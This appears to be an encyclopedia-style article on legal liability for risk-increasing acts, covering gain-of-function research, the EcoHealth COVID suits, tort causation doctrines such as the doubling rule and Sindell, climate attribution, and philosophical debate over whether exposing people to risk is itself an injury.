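# Legal liability for acts that raise the probability of catastrophe

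## How the law treats a danger that has not yet done harm

Legal liability for catastrophic risk is legal responsibility for making an enormous loss more likely, whether or not the loss follows. A loss is catastrophic if it is so large that no wrongdoer could pay for it, from mass death up to human extinction. The rules come mostly from ordinary civil, criminal and regulatory law, much of which developed to deal with smaller events that had already happened, such as road collisions and factory fires. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about how far those rules can apply to a danger that has not yet caused harm.

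In 2012, several groups of scientists produced strains of H5N1 avian influenza that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects. Supporters expected the research to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*). Although the experiments caused no pandemic, the US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of an accident but described the benefits only qualitatively.

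Suppose a laboratory runs a similar experiment that has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic (a figure chosen only for illustration), and no harm results. The experiment is a risk-increasing act, meaning an act that makes a harm more likely, whether or not the harm occurs. Can anyone hold the laboratory to account?

### Civil, criminal and regulatory law

In civil law one party sues another, usually for money. The most relevant branch here is tort law. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, describes it as covering nearly every civil wrong except breach of contract, such as a car accident, a punch in the face or medical malpractice. A successful claimant normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the injury. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. They can also grant an injunction,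 an order to do or stop doing something, which is the main civil remedy for harm that has not yet happened.

Many serious crimes require a result, such as a death for murder, but prosecutors can charge someone with an endangerment offence even if nobody gets hurt, because the crime is creating the danger. Reckless driving is a common example. Prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind as well as an act. Hardly any researcher intends to cause an epidemic, so a charge against a laboratory would probably rest on recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk.

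Regulators set conditions in advance, through licences, inspections or the terms of a grant, and penalise whoever breaks them, even if no one has been harmed. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) addresses almost exactly the experiment described above. Federal agencies may no longer fund work on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, among them easier transmission and resistance to treatment, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. A researcher whose project may have met these criteria must halt it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the oversight rules can lose their grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The National Institutes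 of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued eight days later, kept projects that the agency had already flagged on hold until it had worked out its own requirements.

All this binds only institutions that take federal money. Others are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping the research nationwide would take further legislation. The main federal rules that do bind private laboratories apply to a list of named agents and toxins, which officials update every two years. For that reason, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) regards tort law as the only legal check on most privately funded work of this kind. LASST was writing about an earlier federal policy, but the 2026 policy leaves the same gap.

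### What a claimant has to show

Most tort claims over accidents allege negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered actual damage.

Lawsuits over the origin of COVID-19 show how early such a claim can fail. Susan Heath, whose husband died of the disease in 2021, sued EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. She alleged that the virus had leaked from the institute. In *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her case without deciding where the virus came from. The judges had to assume at that stage that her factual allegations were true, but they found that EcoHealth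 owed no duty of care, because she had stated in her own complaint that it had no supervision or control over the institute. Showing that EcoHealth could foresee the harm would not have helped her. Under New York law foreseeability does not create a duty, because a defendant might otherwise face "unlimited liability to an indeterminate class of persons".

That reasoning makes it hardest to sue over the largest harms, since the victims of a pandemic are about as indeterminate a class as there could be. Two weeks later, New York's Appellate Division, First Department, reasoned the same way in *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), holding that a general duty to society is not enough and that the claimants needed a specific duty owed to them. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026).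 But EcoHealth was accused of paying for research that others carried out, so the rulings leave more room for a claim against a laboratory that handled the virus itself. The federal ruling is also a summary order, which does not bind later courts.

If the laboratory owed a duty, the claimant must next show breach, meaning that it failed to take precautions a reasonable laboratory would have taken. The claimant must also show causation, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. If a laboratory let its air filters decay, but the first patient caught the virus from a bird at a market, the filters did not cause the outbreak. Courts also require a close enough link between the act and the injury, which lawyers call proximate cause. Finally, the claimant must show damage, so an ordinary negligence suit fails if the experiment made nobody ill, even if the laboratory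 was appallingly careless.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm that some activities cause even if nobody was careless. Blasting with dynamite is the textbook case, and Lumen Learning's *Strict Liability* adds fireworks, radioactive materials and certain dangerous animals. A judge decides whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" enough to qualify, while a jury normally decides whether a defendant breached a duty of care.

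Judges have so far refused to apply strict liability to virus research. In another suit against EcoHealth, whose dismissal LASST criticised in a brief to the appeal court, the trial judge reasoned that laboratory accidents are rare, that reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and that the research is extremely valuable. The Second Circuit gave similar reasons and added that Heath, by alleging poor oversight in her negligence claim, had implicitly accepted that care could mitigate the danger. This seems a weak reason to reject strict liability, because care can reduce a risk without removing it. Even after care reduces a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, the expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude) may still be very large. LASST wants strict liability for research on potential pandemic pathogens done at too low a level of biosafety. Even that would not cover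 an experiment that caused no harm, because claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation and damage.

### How firmly a court must be convinced

The standard of proof is how convinced a court must be of a fact. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the fact is more likely than not, which lawyers often express as anything over 50 percent. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil matters where more than money is at stake, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, and many states require it for punitive damages. The phrase has no agreed number, but it is usually taken to mean "highly probable." A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An agency that writes a safety rule generally has a lighter burden than any litigant, since a reviewing court in the United States mostly asks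 whether the agency had a reasoned basis for the rule.

The standard of proof is separate from the size of the risk, which is the probability of the harm. A jury could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that an experiment carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. Good accident records and sound virology might establish that probability very firmly. The civil standard would require a catastrophe to be more than 50 percent likely before a court can act only if the claimant had to prove that the catastrophe will happen.

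### Why catastrophe defeats ordinary liability

Tort law deters carelessness because people expect victims to sue, win and collect damages. After a large enough disaster, victims may do none of these. In the worst cases, no claimant is alive or no court is open. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a harm could be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions. In less extreme cases, the defendant may be bankrupt. Pace and Dixon (2017), in *Assigning Responsibility Following a Catastrophe*, advise planners to allow for the possibility that the most obvious defendant with the money to pay damages "might no longer exist after the dust settles".

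A defendant that survives the catastrophe will usually be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award and so is not deterred by them. Many universities, as Farquhar and colleagues note, insure themselves and do not have the assets to cover a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that commercial insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Roger Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, compares an estimated $16 trillion in economic damage from COVID-19 with the $638 billion of capital in the whole reinsurance market in 2022 (reinsurers insure the insurers).

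Liability gives an institution less incentive to prevent a loss that exceeds its assets. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $16 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1.6 billion. A university with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than those assets, so the same chance costs it $100,000 in expectation, one part in 16,000 of the expected loss it imposes on everyone else. A $10 billion insurance policy, priced at the expected payout, would raise the university's cost to $1 million, which is still only one part in 1,600. The calculation assumes that laboratories respond to such sums. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) describe existing knowledge on that point as limited in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, a report for the research institute RAND.

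Causation can also be hard to prove. If ten laboratories worked with the strain that escaped and all are equally likely to be the source, each has a 10 percent chance of being responsible. A court that applies the ordinary civil standard must find none of them liable, even though it knows that one of them was the source. Climate change raises a different difficulty because every emitter contributes and, as Weil observes, tracing a particular harm to a particular emission is extremely hard.

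A claim can also fail because there are so many victims. The claimants in *Golden* also sued for public nuisance, a wrong against the public for which a private person can recover only if she suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Physical injury normally qualifies, but the Appellate Division, First Department held that it did not in their case because a new virus causes the same kind of injury to everyone it infects. Legislatures also sometimes shield potential defendants from liability. Betsy Grey, a law professor, gives the examples of the federal statute that shielded airlines from liability over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the shields that state and federal lawmakers proposed or enacted for industry during the COVID-19 pandemic.

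### Uncertain source, no harm yet, near miss

People who argue about liability for risk often have different situations in mind. In one, someone has already been harmed, but it is uncertain who caused the harm. Examples include the COVID-19 suits and the claim of a worker with cancer whom several employers exposed to asbestos.

When a laboratory runs a dangerous experiment and nothing goes wrong, there is no loss to trace back to it. Anyone who sues in a US federal court must first show standing, the right to bring the case, which requires a concrete injury that has already happened or is sufficiently imminent. An injunction, a prosecution for endangerment or a regulatory penalty is still possible, but each depends on an estimate of what might have happened or still might.

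A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could easily have become a catastrophe. For example, a researcher handling an enhanced virus pricks her finger through her glove and, by luck, does not fall ill. Any claim for compensation would be tiny, but the accident is better evidence of danger than any forecast made before it.

A real event can fall into more than one of these categories. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, escaped through badly maintained drains from the Pirbright research site in southern England, which a public institute shared with a private vaccine maker. Farmers had already suffered a loss, since they bore the cost of disrupted business, while the government paid for compulsory slaughter. Farquhar and colleagues report that nobody recovered damages, because the authorities could not show negligence by a specific party.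 The outbreak was also a near miss for the country as a whole, as it reached only a handful of farms, whereas the 2001 epidemic had led to the slaughter of more than six million animals.

The usual legal response to a near miss is a duty to report it. American institutions with NIH funding must immediately report any overt or potential exposure in the two highest-containment classes of laboratory when the work involves recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft policy that NIH (2026) released for comment would extend reporting to a wider range of biohazard research and to any incident in those two classes. Weil would go further and impose punitive damages for near misses. Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalties of any sort give laboratories a reason not to report accidents, and they suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report.

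Before anyone can hold the laboratory in the example responsible, the law needs answers to five questions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. What did the experiment increase: the probability of which harm, by how much, and compared with what?
2. Is exposure to that risk already an injury to the people who live with it, or does injury begin only when someone falls ill?
3. What must a claimant, prosecutor or regulator prove about the risk, and how firmly?
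4. Which conditions should an act meet before liability attaches? The philosopher Henry Shue would set aside exact probabilities where the possible loss is massive, the mechanism is well understood and prevention does not cost too much, and McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, builds a proposed international crime on his threshold.
5. Who should pay or face punishment, and when, given that after a catastrophe it may be too late for either?

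## What it means for an act to raise the probability of a catastrophe

The amount by which a risk-increasing act raises the probability of a harm is a subtraction:

*increase = probability with the act − probability at the baseline*

An act raises the probability of a catastrophe if the catastrophe is more likely with the act than without it. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997), a survey of the economics of tort law, calls such an act a prospective cause. A retrospective cause is an act that passes the "but for" test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it.

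An act can cause an accident without having made that kind of accident more likely. In an American case from 1899, a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause of the accident, because a slower car would not have been under the tree when it fell. But a tree can hit a slow streetcar as easily as a fast one, so speeding had not raised the probability of such an accident, and the court declined to blame it. An act can also raise the probability of a harm that something else then causes, as when an experiment makes a pandemic more likely but the pandemic that occurs comes from a poultry market.

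### The choice of baseline

Suppose again that a laboratory's experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance (10 in 100,000) of starting a pandemic, and that proper precautions would cut the chance to 2 in 100,000. The figures are invented, and the table excludes pandemics from other sources.

| Baseline | Probability at the baseline | Change due to the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the experiment | 0 | +10 in 100,000 |
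| The laboratory runs it carefully | 2 in 100,000 | +8 in 100,000 |
| An equally careless rival runs it instead | 10 in 100,000 | 0 |
| A more careless rival runs it instead | 20 in 100,000 | −10 in 100,000 |

In negligence law, the baseline is the careful version of the act. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a stadium owner who builds a 9-foot fence when a reasonable owner would have built a 10-foot one. The owner is liable for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, but not for higher ones, which would have cleared the proper fence too. Under strict liability, where care is no defence, the natural baseline is the absence of the activity.

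The gap between these two baselines is the risk that remains after proper care, here 2 in 100,000. Negligence law holds nobody liable for it. That hardly matters in a stadium, but if the loss is the $16 trillion that Pielke gives for COVID-19, the expected loss from this remaining risk is $320 million.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The last two rows of the table represent a common defence in competitive fields. It works only if the rival would have acted *instead* of the defendant. If the rival was going to run the experiment whether or not the defendant did, the defendant's experiment adds a second chance of a pandemic.

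Accepting the defence that the harm would have happened anyway can let everyone escape liability, even when the defence is factually correct. Jane Stapleton, a legal scholar whose work is discussed in Briscoe's *Of Climate Change, Quantum Physics and Causation* (2022), imagines three people who carelessly push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him. In a passage that Lord Hoffmann quotes in the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the senior British judge Lord Bingham raised a similar worry about asbestos litigation, pointing out that an employer could make itself immune to certain claims by hiring only workers who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

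The defence is also partly circular, because what the rival does depends on the law. If the rival would face the same liability, it may hold back too, and then the right baseline is the first row of the table. The defence is stronger when the rival is beyond the law's reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that stringent liability rules in one country could push AI development into countries with weaker ones. A regulator deciding whether to ban an experiment should take such displacement into account. But it is a poor excuse for a laboratory that ran its experiment carelessly, since running it carefully would have kept the rival out just as well.

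### Probability in the world and probability on the evidence

"Probability" can mean a feature of the world or a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports a prediction. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, a radioactive atom has a real chance of decaying in the next hour, regardless of what anyone knows about it. A modified virus either has or lacks the mutations it needs to spread between people, so a "10 percent chance" that it has them describes virologists' knowledge.

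Judges tend to assume that causes are fixed and that only the evidence is uncertain. Lord Hoffmann wrote in a 2005 medical case that "everything has a determinate cause." Briscoe regards this assumption as a leftover from Newtonian physics. She wants courts to accept, as epidemiologists and many philosophers of science do, that a cause may simply be something that raises the probability of its effect. Her reform may not depend on whether the world is determinate, because a court that cannot find out what happened has to rely on the evidence either way.

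The law can use only probability relative to evidence, and it has to specify whose evidence and at what time. To decide whether an act was careless, courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known when acting. If courts used the defendant's actual beliefs, a laboratory could reduce its legal risk by not looking for danger. If they used hindsight, they would condemn people for ignoring what nobody knew. Lord Hoffmann supposes in *Barker* that it became negligent in 1962 to leave workers unprotected from asbestos. Exposure in 1960 would then not be negligent, though it was as dangerous as exposure in 1964, which would be. When courts decide causation, however, they can use everything science has learned by the time of the trial.

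The two probabilities in the subtraction must also be based on the same evidence. If a laboratory commissions an honest safety study and learns that its work is ten times as dangerous as anyone had thought, the estimated probability of catastrophe rises, even though the study has not put anybody in danger.

### The attributable fraction and the doubling rule

After a catastrophe, a court needs to know how likely it is that the act was responsible. Suppose an act lifts the risk from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. In 10,000 worlds without the act, 200 would suffer the catastrophe, and in 10,000 worlds with it, 210 would. The act accounts for ten of those 210. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction:

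*(2.1 − 2) / 2.1 = 0.1 / 2.1 ≈ 5 percent*

A claimant who must show that the act more likely than not caused the catastrophe loses by a wide margin. The probability that the act was the cause exceeds 50 percent only if the act more than doubles the baseline risk. An American reference manual for judges set the same threshold in 1994, a relative risk above 2.0, in a passage that the legal blog Schachtman Law quotes.

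In the case that became the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the trial judge applied this doubling rule to a very small risk. Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. She had breathed a little asbestos at the factory where she worked, as well as the traces in ordinary air. The judge found that the job had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. The increase was 18 percent, which gives an attributable fraction of about 15 percent, so he dismissed the claim. Her daughter won on appeal, but only because British judges had already made an exception for mesothelioma.

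Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court, accepted the logic of the doubling rule for some other diseases. But he called a relative risk just above 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding, partly because the underlying surveys may be unreliable. The arithmetic also counts only the *extra* catastrophes, so the fraction understates how often an act is responsible if the act causes some that would otherwise have come from another source.

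The rule has the strange effect of giving people more freedom to add to a catastrophic risk when that risk is already high. If the same increase of 0.1 percentage points starts from a baseline of 0.05 percent, the risk triples, the attributable fraction is 67 percent, and the defendant owes full damages. If it starts from 2 percent, the defendant owes nothing. Yet if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the act adds 1,000 expected deaths in both cases. Thirty firms that each add 0.1 points to a 2 percent baseline raise the risk to 5 percent. Together they account for 60 percent of that risk, but each accounts for only 2 percent, so none is liable.

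### Sindell, Fairchild, Barker and loss of chance

Courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary rule for people who have already been hurt. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. In an earlier case, the court hearing hers had considered two hunters who both fired carelessly towards a third man, and had required each to prove that the shot that hit the man was not his. It thought this requirement too harsh on the five drug companies before it, since one of the roughly 195 others might have made the pills.

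In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California instead allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in her injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. That answer is good when there are thousands of victims and the errors even out, but weaker for a catastrophe that happens once, where a firm with a 5 percent share either caused the whole disaster or had nothing to do with it.

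The British exception began with the House of Lords' decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Workers with mesothelioma had breathed asbestos in several jobs, and doctors had no way to identify which exposure had made them ill. The judges held that a claimant only had to show that the defendant had materially increased the risk.

Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two careless employers and later for himself. In *Barker*, a majority of the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for the part of the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann compared the employers to people who hold different numbers of tickets in a raffle. Parliament overrode this rule for mesothelioma the same year and made each responsible employer liable for the full damages, but proportional liability survives elsewhere. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the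 Court of Appeal upheld an award that divided damages for a man's lung cancer among six defendants according to how much each had increased his risk.

If ten laboratories might have released a virus and all had been careless, the approach in *Barker* would make each pay a tenth of the damages. It would not help claimants if the possible causes worked in different ways. The judges in *Barker* limited the exception to rule out cases like that of a baby who went blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, when any of four other conditions could have caused his blindness. People who sued after a collapse that might have begun with a virus, a cyberattack or a war would have the same problem. Some American commentators have proposed a broader rule. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a hostile account, calls it "proportional causation" and explains that a claimant with a 1 percent case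 would recover 1 percent of her damages.

The doctrine of loss of chance treats the lost opportunity itself as the damage. English courts have long compensated people for losing the chance to win a contest or a lawsuit. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005) they refused to do the same for a patient whose doctor had carelessly dismissed a cancerous lump as benign. The delay had reduced his chance of survival, but he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have saved him. Some American states allow such claims.

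These doctrines all divide up a loss that has already happened, so none of them covers a risk that has not come about. Sindell had a tumour, and even Mr Gregg had cancer. In *Barker*, Lord Scott explained that the shares of the risk add up to 100 percent once the disease has appeared, and that a worker who never falls ill has no claim. If the experiment causes no pandemic, the laboratory owes no damages under these doctrines.

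### Acts that work through other people

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some group will try to make a pandemic virus in the next decade, and that a scientist's published protocol raises the chance that an attempt would succeed from 1 percent to 3 percent. The protocol then triples the probability of a pandemic from this source, from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, which easily satisfies the doubling rule. But the deaths would also depend on someone else's deliberate crime. Courts often treat such a crime as breaking the chain of proximate cause, unless it is the crime the defendant should have guarded against.

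American law also holds people liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. The rule, which the Supreme Court of California quotes in *Sindell*, covers a person who gives "substantial assistance or encouragement" while knowing that the other's conduct is a breach of duty. A scientist who publishes openly rarely has such knowledge about any particular reader.

Liability is even harder to impose for speeding up a race. Weil describes an AI developer that releases details of its model and training process. Lagging companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for what follows. Treating the competitors as joint wrongdoers would probably fail too, unless legislators made AI firms collectively liable. Sindell argued that the drug companies had acted in concert because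 they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but the court said this did not amount to a common plan.

Weil's conclusion is about liability, and the increase in risk may still be real. That increase also bears on the defence that someone else would have done the same thing. A developer that cites its rivals' likely behaviour to argue that its own contribution was small must also count the haste that its release provoked in them.

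### Harm with many contributors

Climate change involves so many emitters that the but-for test almost always fails. Briscoe describes a New Zealand case, *Smith v Fonterra*, in which the appeal judges doubted that the claimant would have escaped harm even if none of the companies he sued had emitted anything. The country's Supreme Court revived his claim in 2024. In Germany, the trial court in *Lliuya v RWE* found no linear chain from one source of emissions to one instance of damage.

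The climate scientist Myles Allen suggested a partial way to measure how much an act raises the probability of a catastrophe. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether anyone would ever be able to sue for damage to the climate. He analyzes a flood or heatwave as an epidemiologist analyzes a death, by estimating how much of the risk came from an outside influence, such as greenhouse gases. His slides, *Operational attribution*, define P1 as the probability of the event under current conditions and P0 as the probability of a similar event without that influence. The attributable fraction is (P1 − P0) / P1. If emissions make a flood ten times as likely, they account for 90 percent of the risk.

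Allen and his colleagues applied this to the European heatwave of 2003, which killed thousands of people. According to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004), they found that emissions had at least doubled the risk and more likely quadrupled it, which implies an attributable fraction of 50 to 75 percent. Allen thought the human share was getting close to what a court might require. Results for other events are less decisive. Pall and colleagues (2011) studied the floods of autumn 2000 in England and Wales. In nine out of ten cases their models showed that emissions had raised the risk by more than 20 percent, and in two out of three by more than 90 percent. An increase of exactly 90 percent gives an attributable fraction of 47 percent, just below the 50 percent threshold.

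All these fractions describe humanity's emissions as a whole. If risk rises in proportion to emissions, a company responsible for 1 percent of them accounts for less than 1 percent of the risk of the heatwave. Allen's method can connect the weather to climate change, but it cannot by itself show that any single emitter doubled the risk, as the doubling rule requires.

The International Court of Justice separated the same two steps in its advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. Scientists can often establish whether a climatic event or trend is due to human activity, but the claimant must prove case by case how much of the damage is due to a particular state. The judges kept their existing test, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. They rejected some participants' argument that causation could never be proved and others' argument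 that courts should presume it. They considered the test flexible enough for climate change but gave no figure, so it is unclear whether a state with 2 percent of emissions would meet it. An injured state may pursue one contributor without pursuing the rest. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns states rather than companies.

The International Court of Justice went further than the tort cases by treating a state as responsible as soon as it breaches an international obligation, whether or not damage follows. Causation matters only when another state seeks reparation. A government that fails to take proper care in regulating its emitters can therefore have a duty to end the breach even if nobody can trace a flood to that government. By contrast, a private claimant who sues for negligence before the catastrophe can point only to the risk.

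## Whether exposing people to a risk is itself an injury

A claimant who has only been exposed to a risk has a case only if that exposure counts as an injury, or at least as a wrong that calls for compensation. Philosophers usually test this idea with an example of Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He never does it again, and she never finds out.

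This is a "pure" risk, one that leads to no harm and that the person exposed to it doesn't know about. If the woman had woken up, she might have been terrified or moved house, and those would be ordinary harms. Nearly everyone agrees that the man did something seriously wrong, and a prosecutor could charge him with endangerment. But people disagree about whether he owes *her* anything.

The argument that exposing someone to a risk injures them has three premises. People have an interest in being safe, as well as in not getting hurt. A dangerous act sets back that interest as soon as someone commits it. And two equally dangerous acts should not have different legal consequences just because one turned out badly. If a man points a partly loaded revolver at a woman, her claim therefore arises when he pulls the trigger, whether or not the gun fires. Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and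 Liability for Increasing Risks*, is among the legal scholars who treat the creation of risk as a wrong that deserves compensation. He holds that it is unfair to judge people by information they did not have when they acted, including how things turned out.

### The interest in safety

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have an interest in safety because they want not to be at risk, and that exposing them to risk frustrates this desire. The obvious objection is that people want safety only as a means of not getting hurt. Someone who hopes for a dry Saturday because she plans to paint her fence gains nothing from the sunshine if she stays indoors. Similarly, a sleeper who was at risk of being shot but wasn't shot got what she ultimately wanted. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account against such objections, while acknowledging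 that it is widely unpopular and that most writers think pure risk does no harm.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people reduces their autonomy by narrowing their options. A hidden trap in a field, for example, takes away the option of stepping there, even from a walker who never goes near it. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, objects that risk limits options only in a metaphorical sense. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and the gun does not fire, it is hard to name an option that the sleeper lost. The account also has difficulty explaining why it is wrong to put babies at risk, since they do not yet make autonomous choices, although playing Russian roulette on a baby is at least as bad as playing it on an adult.

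*Proportional Liability* (Fischer, 1993), a critical survey of proposals to base damages on probability, contains a more material version of the premise. A person exposed to a toxin has a shorter actuarial life expectancy. In theory, she will pay more for life insurance, and if someone else later kills her, her family will recover less because she had fewer years to lose. Fischer doubts that every significant exposure affects premiums or awards. Neither effect could happen to the sleeper, because no insurer will ever learn about that night.

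### Whether a risk does anything to the person exposed

Even if people have an interest in safety, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry doubts that a risk can set back that interest under either meaning of probability.

If the risk is relative to evidence, it may exist only in someone's mind. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines an attacker who plays Russian roulette on a man on a park bench but has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence there is a one-in-six chance that she will kill him, but there is actually no chance, and her false belief does not affect him.

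If the risk is a feature of the world, it is hard to say how large it was. Perry treats such a probability as a frequency, the share of similar acts that cause harm. Spinning the cylinder and pulling the trigger fires the bullet one time in six, while pulling the trigger on an empty chamber never does. If the world is deterministic, one can always narrow the class of similar acts until the probability is zero or one. In practice, Perry observes, people stop at the narrowest class for which they have reasonable data. Whether the sleeper suffered a harm would then depend on how much other people know, which is odd because an injury such as a broken leg exists whether or not anyone knows about it.

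Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the relevant probability is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows every relevant fact that it is possible to know. A risk in this sense depends on facts outside anyone's mind, as temperature does, and can affect a person who is unaware of it. This definition preserves the claim that risk can be a harm, but it excludes many of the cases the claim was supposed to cover. In another of Rowe's examples, a machine shuffles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at someone if it draws number 13. Stefánsson accepts that if a perfect predictor could foresee with certainty that 13 would not come up, the person in front of the gun faced no risk. By the same reasoning, the sleeper may have faced none, because anyone who opened the revolver after the spin could have seen where the bullet was. A laboratory whose modified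 virus turned out to be unable to spread between people would also have endangered nobody, however recklessly it behaved.

Treating risk as a harm also makes it difficult to add up the harm once an injury occurs. Suppose a firm exposes one worker to a 50 percent chance of an electric shock and another to a 25 percent chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If the risk was a harm in addition to the shock, the first worker has suffered more, although their injuries are identical. Finkelstein's answer is that the injury, when it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk. But if the shock is a loss of 100, and the risks had already left the workers worse off by 50 and 25, the same shock makes the first worker worse off by a further 50 and the second by a further 75.

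### Luck

When two equally careless hunters fire at the same man and only one hits him, ordinary negligence law makes that hunter pay for everything and the other pay nothing, though they differ only in luck. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, find this arbitrary, but they concede that the objection begs the question against anyone who thinks tort law exists to repair losses. On that view, only the hunter who hit the man has caused a loss to repair. Ignoring outcomes would not remove luck entirely either, because a drunk driver who happens to choose an empty road endangers hardly anyone.

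Fischer gives an example in which the ordinary rule seems sensible. A motorist drives carelessly ten times, each time with a 10 percent chance of hitting a different pedestrian and causing $50,000 of damage. She hits one of them. If exposure to risk were itself an injury, she would owe each of the ten pedestrians $5,000. Under the ordinary rule, she owes $50,000 to the one she hit, and Fischer thinks most people strongly prefer that result.

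The motorist pays $50,000 either way, because her luck averages out over ten trips. Luck does not average out for a laboratory that runs a single experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The laboratory will almost certainly pay nothing, but if it does start a pandemic, it will owe more than it can pay. The complaint about luck is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for road accidents, where it is fairly weak.

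### A wrong that need not be a harm

The philosopher David McCarthy holds that everyone has a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, and that whoever infringes a right generally owes compensation. His theory does not require risk itself to be a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta call it the risk–liability theory and defend it.

Compensation for a risk can take more than one form. Someone who imposes a one-in-ten chance of a $100 loss could pay $10 immediately, which McCarthy calls the direct payment rule, or guarantee to pay the full $100 if the loss occurs, which he calls the natural lottery rule. The guarantee leaves the other person no worse off in expectation, so it counts as full compensation for the risk even if no money is ever paid. On this view, negligence law already compensates everyone a careless driver endangers, because it guarantees each of them payment if they are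 injured.

Arthur Ripstein, another legal philosopher, objects that a theory of liability for risk cannot explain why carelessness is the basis of liability or why damages match the claimant's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta answer that the natural lottery rule explains the match, and that "imposing a risk" can be defined as breaching the duty of care. They accept Perry's argument that risk relative to evidence is not a harm, but say it does not affect their position, because whether an act is *wrong* can depend on what a reasonable person would have expected at the time. The man with the revolver did not know that the chamber was empty.

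They concede that Ripstein's view probably describes existing law better than theirs does. In cases such as *Sindell*, the DES case, courts shifted the burden of proving causation but did not abolish the requirement. The paper also leaves aside his broader objection that liability for risk would rest on a different basis from liability in the rest of the law.

McCarthy's theory matters most where a guarantee is worthless. In one of his examples, scientists experimenting in a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she gets the cancer, no award will make up for her early death. But she might have agreed to such a small risk beforehand for a modest payment, so the scientists can compensate her more easily for the risk than for the cancer.

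Everyone put at risk by a dangerous virus experiment is in Jones's position, with the added problem that the laboratory could not honour its guarantee. If McCarthy is right that risk calls for compensation, a judgment-proof laboratory has not provided any and owes something now. McCarthy's view seems a better basis for liability before a catastrophe than the claim that risk is a harm, because it withstands the objections about blanks and empty chambers.

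### A one-in-a-billion risk to everyone alive

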